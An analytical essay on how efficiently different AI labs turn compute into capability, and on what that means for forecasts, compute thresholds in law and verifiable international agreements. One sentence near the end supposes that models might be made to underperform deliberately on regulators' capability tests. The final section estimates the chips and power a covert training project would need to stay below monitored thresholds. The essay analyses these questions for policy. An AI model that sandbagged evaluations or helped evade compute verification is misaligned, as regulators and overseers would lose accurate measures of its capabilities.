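The catch-up times assume that the follower always has the latest methods and that the model it wants to match stays the same. At a factor of 1, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, methods don't improve and the follower never catches up.

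The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study used held-out loss and models released up to 2023. Reasoning methods, which came later, raise benchmark scores but hardly change that loss, so later estimates based on benchmarks should be higher.

The MIRI estimate measures catch-up, or how much less compute later developers need to match an earlier model's score. Those developers know the score is possible, and they can aim for the benchmark or learn from the earlier model's outputs. If an estimate includes models made from larger ones, such as NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, but leaves out the larger models' compute, it measures how little compute a later developer needs to catch up and overstates how much less compute frontier models need.

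Estimates from benchmarks also depend heavily on how many points extra compute adds. Suppose new models score 6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than year-old models trained with the same compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, as it roughly did for the smaller Llama 3.1 models, methods became 4 times as compute-efficient over the year. If it adds only 3 points, as for the larger ones, they became 100 times as efficient. Much of Epoch AI's range could come from this assumption alone.

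The MIT regression on 809 models gives a figure near the low end, roughly 3.5-fold a year. This comes from a 7.5-fold gain shared by all developers between periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. Because the figure leaves out reasoning models and covers shared progress, it reflects published methods better than what the best lab can do.

### Two labs that had trailed

Meta and xAI both had plenty of compute but got disappointing results in 2025. After Llama 4, Meta set up a superintelligence lab and hired heavily, which makes it a good test of whether new staff bring better methods with them. A year after Llama 4, Meta did better with Muse Spark. That fits the idea that the new staff brought better methods, but Meta may also have used far more compute. Llama 4 Maverick took only a seventeenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta could have trained a model with ten times Maverick's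 compute and still used less than it did for Llama 3.1 405B.

To separate the two explanations, Meta would have to publish Muse Spark's active parameters and training tokens, or train a small model with the new recipe and compare it with an older model trained with equal compute. Outsiders can't count the parameters of a model with closed weights. Just before the launch, Epoch AI wrote that Meta was moving away from open weights, although Meta apparently planned to offer open versions "eventually".

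xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, a year after Grok 4. The model scored 54 on a broad index of benchmarks and came fourth, behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Grok 4.3 had scored 16 points lower.

Elon Musk said that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. If the share of active parameters stayed the same, pretraining took three times the compute with the same number of training tokens, or nine times with triple the tokens. Musk gave only the total number of parameters, so the number of active parameters may have less than tripled.

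Post-training probably improved as well. Grok 4.5 matched GPT-5.5 on coding tasks at about half the cost per task, and it used over 60 percent fewer output tokens than Opus 4.8 on the main index. A larger model doesn't automatically write shorter answers or use tools better. Artificial Analysis describes two other changes as common in larger models: accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 35 to 52 percent, and the model more often gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. Without a figure for training compute, we can't tell whether the company now gets more from its compute than it did with Grok 4.

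### Are open Chinese models catching up?

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which generally have much less compute than the American leaders. The gap between these models and the best closed ones is therefore a test of how well followers can keep up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that open models had been about four months behind since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

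At the index's average pace of about 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month figure therefore implies that the closed frontier was moving faster than usual or in uneven jumps. When the frontier speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, give a more optimistic account. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test models from each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. In their data, the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves with each new era. They describe a cycle in which an advance puts one lab ahead until the others reverse-engineer it and catch up.

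These results don't contradict Epoch AI's, because by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the closed labs have released better ones. Open developers can therefore copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still be four months behind. Three eras are very few to base a trend on, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks partly by judgement.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed steady because the ratio of American to Chinese compute hasn't changed much. The four-month figure gives a rough estimate of how much followers make up through efficiency. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and a four-month lag equals a gap in effective compute of about 24^(1/3), or 2.9 times. A lab four months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute would then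 have made up a factor of about 3.5 through better methods, distillation or tuning to benchmarks. With the MIRI researcher's highest estimate, that factor would be only about 1.6.

Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. The 10 million or more exchanges attributed to MiniMax would come to about 100 billion tokens, assuming around 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

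Others doubt that distillation is the main reason these models are good, because followers still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. Cloutier and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as open models that can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow, and Z.ai isn't among the three companies that Anthropic named. Z.ai may still have used distillation, but a strong open model apparently doesn't need copying on the scale that Anthropic alleges.

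Attempts to settle the dispute by analyzing the models' writing are inconclusive. Researchers can check whether the words and phrases that one model uses unusually often are also common in another's writing. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this evidence, and it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

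The lag may grow in the next two or three years if American companies build data centres faster than Chinese ones can buy or rent chips. In that case, a longer lag wouldn't show that efficient methods had stopped spreading.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that a lead might grow comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, ending in late October, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, and records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning,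 according to a METR passage quoted by thezvi. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

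Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

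METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may still have grown, but its growth didn't speed up enough to explain the faster progress. Benjamin Todd had earlier raised the possibility that an unusually large increase in training compute explained one strong model, Mythos, though he said in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. METR's finding makes that a poor explanation for the overall trend, but it could still be true of Mythos.

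METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8 and everything else about 0.2. Anthropic's staff still direct the research and mostly use Claude as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

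Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates would have been especially useful because JS Denain of Epoch AI had said in September that the labs' published data weren't strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, and that compute multipliers in pretraining were among the things insiders might see first (transcript in Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

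Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently believes it has methods its rivals lack. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether that is true.

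If methods found with the help of AI stay private, leads should grow. Suppose that before the acceleration, methods improved sixfold a year and took six months to spread, giving a 2.4-fold lead. At twice that pace, they would improve 36-fold a year, and the same delay would give a sixfold lead. At 1.3 times the original pace, METR's low figure, the lead would be 3.2-fold. The effect of a doubling could be larger, because METR's estimate covers progress from all sources, and if compute growth didn't speed up, the whole increase must have come from methods.

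Followers would also find the best models harder to distil or use in their own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models in METR's data between July and October 2026. Epoch AI expects that leading companies could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of their compute to followers' compute stays constant, because they can run more copies of the best models on their own research. OpenAI also reports that AI is speeding up its research, so the gap could open between a few leading labs and everyone else, not only between Anthropic and its rivals.

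But AI can also help followers reverse-engineer a method. If followers' delay fell from six months to three while methods improved 36-fold a year, the lead would again be 2.4-fold (36^0.25). Cloutier and colleagues found that open models catch up twice as fast in each era, which suggests that such a fall is possible.

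## What do the gaps mean for forecasting capability from compute?

Most compute-based forecasts apply a single efficiency figure to whichever lab is leading. If a lab needs three times as much compute as the forecast assumes, the forecast is wrong by about eight months of growth in training compute, and if it needs ten times as much, by about 17 months. These errors matter most for predictions about a particular lab, and for laws and proposed treaties that treat training compute as a sign of what a model can do.

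### From compute to a capability score

To make such a forecast, the forecaster projects training compute, multiplies it by the expected gain in efficiency, and converts the resulting effective compute into some measure of capability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this with only eight parameters. It assumes that compute (C) grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency (S) was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Effective compute, C × S, therefore grows about 13-fold a year at first. The model converts it into f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

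f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(CS) − ln E)))

E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises after that. The median forecast is that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research by late 2032.

S describes the best AI, so a lab with methods M times as efficient has an effective compute of M × C × S. If 1/v is 2.5, which is within METR's range, and a lab is forecast to reach 50 percent automation, the true share is 61 percent if the lab is three times as efficient as assumed and 72 percent if it is ten times as efficient. In the model, the speed-up in research labour is 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share, so it would be 2.6 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, instead of 2.

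The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a more detailed model. Its August 2026 version makes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. The line starts at the current best score, 161, and rises by 15 points a year. At METR's 13-fold yearly growth, this means that ten times the effective compute adds

15 / log10(13) ≈ 13.5 points

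and a lab three times less efficient than the leader scores about 6 points lower with the same compute. The Llama 3.1 models suggested only 3 to 10 points for ten times the compute, so this conversion is itself uncertain. The group now shows ECI by default on its website instead of effective compute, partly because it finds the idea that a single training compute figure determines capability "increasingly fraught".

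*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses the leading project's compute. The lab with the most compute may not have the best methods, so forecasters have to be careful about which lab's efficiency they combine with that compute. For example, multiplying xAI's compute by Anthropic's efficiency would give the score of a model that neither company is building.

### How many months is a gap worth?

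If compute grows by a factor of g a year, an efficiency gap of M is worth

12 × ln(M) / ln(g) months

of growth. The answer depends a good deal on g:

| Yearly growth | What grows at this rate | Gap of 3 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compute in METR's projection for 2030 | 19 months | 40 months |
| 2.6 | Compute in METR's projection until 2029 | 14 months | 29 months |
| 5 | The largest training runs, according to Epoch AI | 8 months | 17 months |
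| 13 | Effective compute in METR's projection for 2026 | 5 months | 11 months |

A forecaster can use the growth rate of compute to estimate how long a less efficient lab would need to make up the gap with larger training runs alone. Estimating how far behind the frontier the lab's models will be requires the growth rate of effective compute, because the frontier also advances through better methods. When compute growth slows, a lab needs longer to make up for poor methods with more chips.

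The compute figure may also be wrong. If it and the estimate of the lab's efficiency could each independently be off by a factor of 3, the combined error is a factor of about 4.7, or about 12 months of growth at fivefold per year.

These errors are large for a forecast of next year's models but small for a forecast a decade ahead. METR found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, the one that controls how quickly AI masters longer tasks, could move the date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for that milestone three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up research.

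### One lab's next model or the best model of all

The best model from several labs is easier to forecast than the next model from one of them, because one lab's bad luck matters less if another does well. Suppose five labs have equal compute, and their efficiency varies independently around the average with a standard deviation of a factor of 3 (on a logarithmic scale). A forecast for a single lab is then typically off by a factor of 3, or eight months at fivefold annual growth.

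The most efficient of the five labs is, on average, 3.6 times as efficient as the typical lab, but this lead varies by only a factor of about 2.1. A forecast based on earlier leading models already includes the average lead, so its typical error falls to between five and six months.

Some errors affect all five labs, so picking the best lab doesn't reduce them. For example, methods across the industry may improve faster than expected, or extra compute may add fewer points than expected. If there is also a shared error with a standard deviation of a factor of 3, the typical error is 12 months for one lab and 10 months for the best of five, so picking the best lab loses most of its advantage.

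An older forecast shows how large a shared error can be. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted artificial general intelligence for 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With the newer data, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Knowing a lab's average efficiency doesn't remove the error in forecasting its next model either. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between a developer's models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If efficiency is log-normally distributed, the standard deviation is a factor of 4.3, equivalent to nearly 11 months. That is probably too high for a frontier lab's main models, because errors in the compute figures widen the gap.

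### What different labs' models have in common

Labs differ in how much capability they get from compute, but the relation between general capability and skill at a particular task may be much the same for all of them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested this on existing models. They call the result an observational scaling law, because they didn't have to train any models to find it. It has two parts:

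S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

ln(y_m / (1 − y_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α

S_m is a short list of numbers describing the general capabilities of model m, C_m is its training compute, and y_m is its score on the task to be predicted. Each model family f, such as Llama 2, has its own values of θ_f and ν_f, which determine how much capability it gets from compute. The second formula has no family-specific values, so two models with the same general capabilities should get the same score on the task, regardless of who trained them or how much compute they used.

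To measure general capability, the researchers collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and looked for the combinations of scores that varied most between models. The main combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. Within a family, the main combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

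The method also gives each model a compute multiplier relative to a reference family, here Llama 2. Since θ_f can differ between families, this multiplier may change with model size.

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The test included tasks, such as unscrambling words, on which models seem to improve suddenly at some size. Predictions from general capability were accurate, and clearly better than those from training compute. In another test, they predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, using only weaker models and without a compute figure for GPT-4. Programming skill was especially important to this prediction.

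They also published predictions in May 2024 for models that didn't exist yet. By September, 20 new models had come out, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. The researchers did this check themselves. All 20 models came out before OpenAI's o1, so the check doesn't show whether the relation held for reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues' later results give some reason to doubt that it did. The best mathematics scores for a given amount of compute kept rising while the best MMLU-Pro scores hardly moved, so the relation between general knowledge and mathematics had changed.

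Observational scaling laws are not enough to predict how capable a lab's next model will be, because that still depends on the lab's own θ_f and ν_f. They are useful once the model exists or the lab has released smaller models trained in the same way. Forecasters can then use a few benchmarks that are easy to run to predict results on tasks that take more resources to test.

### Testing forecasts on known results

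xAI offers a good test of forecasts that assume equal efficiency, because it did the largest known training runs of early and mid-2025. Suppose a forecaster had started from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its 130 points and 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and assumed that xAI was as efficient as Anthropic. The forecast for each Grok model adds points for xAI's extra compute and for general progress in methods since June 2024. The table shows the results for two assumptions about what compute is worth. Both assume that scores rise by 15 points a year in total and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year, with better methods supplying the rest of the rise.

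| Model | Forecast with 13.5 points per tenfold compute | Forecast with 3 points per tenfold compute | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 148 to 159 | 142 to 144 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | 153 to 163 | 147 to 150 | 147.4 |

Grok 3 did worse than either forecast. With the higher value for compute, it fell short by 9 to 20 points, or 7 to 16 months of progress at the frontier. Part of the shortfall may arise because the tested version of Grok 3 answers without reasoning first, while the assumed progress in methods includes reasoning. Grok 4 does reason, and its score is at the bottom of the lower forecast. So the assumption of equal efficiency fails for Grok 3, but whether it holds for Grok 4 depends on how many points compute is worth. Both forecasts were also made in hindsight, using growth rates that nobody knew for certain in 2024.

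A lab's earlier scores, combined with the general trend over time, can predict its next model's score better than compute does. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so compute alone would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5's 137 points. Adding eight months of the general trend, at 15 points a year, to o1's 142.3 gives 152, close to the actual 150. For Grok 4, xAI's extra compute alone would have added at most about 2 points to Grok 3's score. Five months of the general trend would have added 6, and the actual gain was 8.7.

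The trend can also change without warning, as it did in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90 percent. If the score has risen by 15 points a year since then, it rose by about 8 points a year before. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been about 11 points too low when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025.

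A trend in scores doesn't show what would happen if compute growth changed, so compute-based models are more useful for that question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's past spending on compute and its own projections up to 2030. It finds that, with the expected slowdown in compute growth, an AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper presents this scenario as mainly illustrative.

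Held-out loss can show whether a lab's base model has improved, but it would have missed the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, because the two models had nearly the same loss. A sensible forecast for a lab's next model starts from the lab's best recent score and adds progress at the usual rate. The forecaster can then adjust for a known change in the base model or in the growth of compute.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, its own forecast scenario from April 2025, depending on the measures used. In the scenario, Chinese AI was about six months behind the leading American company by mid-2026. The measured gap on ECI was about seven months.

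### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model comes with extra duties, including safety testing and reporting of serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models from 2025 show how poorly either line separates strong models from weak ones:

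| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 to 4.6 × 10^26 | 138.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 141.6 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Pretraining below 1.3 × 10^25 | 145.3 | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 136.5 | No | No |

Grok 3 is the only one of the four models above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although two of the others score higher. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would also be below that threshold. Anthropic could still count as a large frontier developer if it has at least one model above the threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It would then have to publish a safety framework, but SB 53 would require transparency reports only for its new models above the threshold. A Claude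 model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above the EU's threshold.

Both laws count more than pretraining compute. SB 53 includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The EU's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The additional compute could put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the EU threshold. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3 percent below the threshold, and DeepSeek also trained several specialist models to teach it.

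Fine-tuning by another company is harder to cover. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek turned a base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero with less than 4 percent of the pretraining compute, so another company could make a similar change to an open model and stay far below the one-third threshold.

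Compute thresholds are most defensible as a first filter. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. A threshold also spares small developers the cost of detailed safety evaluations, and regulators can look more closely at the models above it. The EU AI Act partly works this way, since a provider can argue that its model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

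Differences in efficiency make a compute threshold less selective. Suppose a typical lab needs 10^26 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous ability, and the most efficient lab needs a tenth of that. To cover both, the threshold has to be 10^25 FLOP, which will also cover many harmless models from less efficient labs. Better methods add to the problem by lowering the compute needed over time. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 4 × 10^24 in two years.

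A fixed threshold also covers more models as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. The true number may be lower if other leading labs, like Anthropic, keep most of their models below that level.

Governments could regulate how companies divide their compute instead of the size of a training run. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. An efficient lab would still get more from its 5 percent than its rivals would from theirs, so under the proposal the government would also measure capability, with something like ECI, and adjust the shares.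 A company might deliberately make its models do badly on such tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

Another option would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. If governments could run the system well, the group would prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating the risk at each company. A company that found a more efficient method would then face stricter limits only if the method made its work more dangerous. But these estimates are subjective, and companies would press the assessors to keep them low.

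### Agreements verified through compute

Compute is attractive for international agreements because large numbers of chips are hard to make in secret. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the two countries don't trust each other. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

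Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train started a debate about whether international AI agreements could work. The commenter backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for such agreements and pointed to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for one. Under Plan A, companies would publish their advances in training methods, which the proposal treats as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use those methods. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train them.

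A hidden project could do 10^26 FLOP of training in a year with about 8,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent utilisation. The chips would need roughly 12 megawatts of power, far less than the hundreds of megawatts that a frontier lab can devote to one run. A project using 10^25 FLOP over the same period would need about 800 chips.

Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods from later in 2026 are three times as efficient, a model of that level still takes 10^26 FLOP, and a stronger one takes more. Another commenter expects covert projects to be easier than Plan A assumes, which would mean a pause couldn't last as long.

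That seems to describe the effect better than saying verification has failed. If the dangerous level takes 10^26 FLOP and a hidden project can manage only 10^25, the project needs methods ten times as efficient. It would have them in 17 months if efficiency improved fivefold a year, or in 40 months if it improved twofold a year.

The project would also need access to the best methods. Anthropic's figure shows what a leading lab can do with techniques it keeps secret, and a covert team without them might need several times as much compute. Publishing those techniques, as Plan A proposes, would remove this obstacle to covert projects. A research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose would slow the improvement of training methods. Verifying such a ban is harder than counting chips, since some useful experiments take very little compute.

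A limit on the compute used in a single training run would do little to slow the search for better methods. Final training runs account for a small share of labs' spending on research compute, so a lab could obey the limit and use the rest of its chips for experiments. A limit on a lab's total research compute would restrict those experiments too, but inspectors would have to check how the lab used its chips as well as how many it had.
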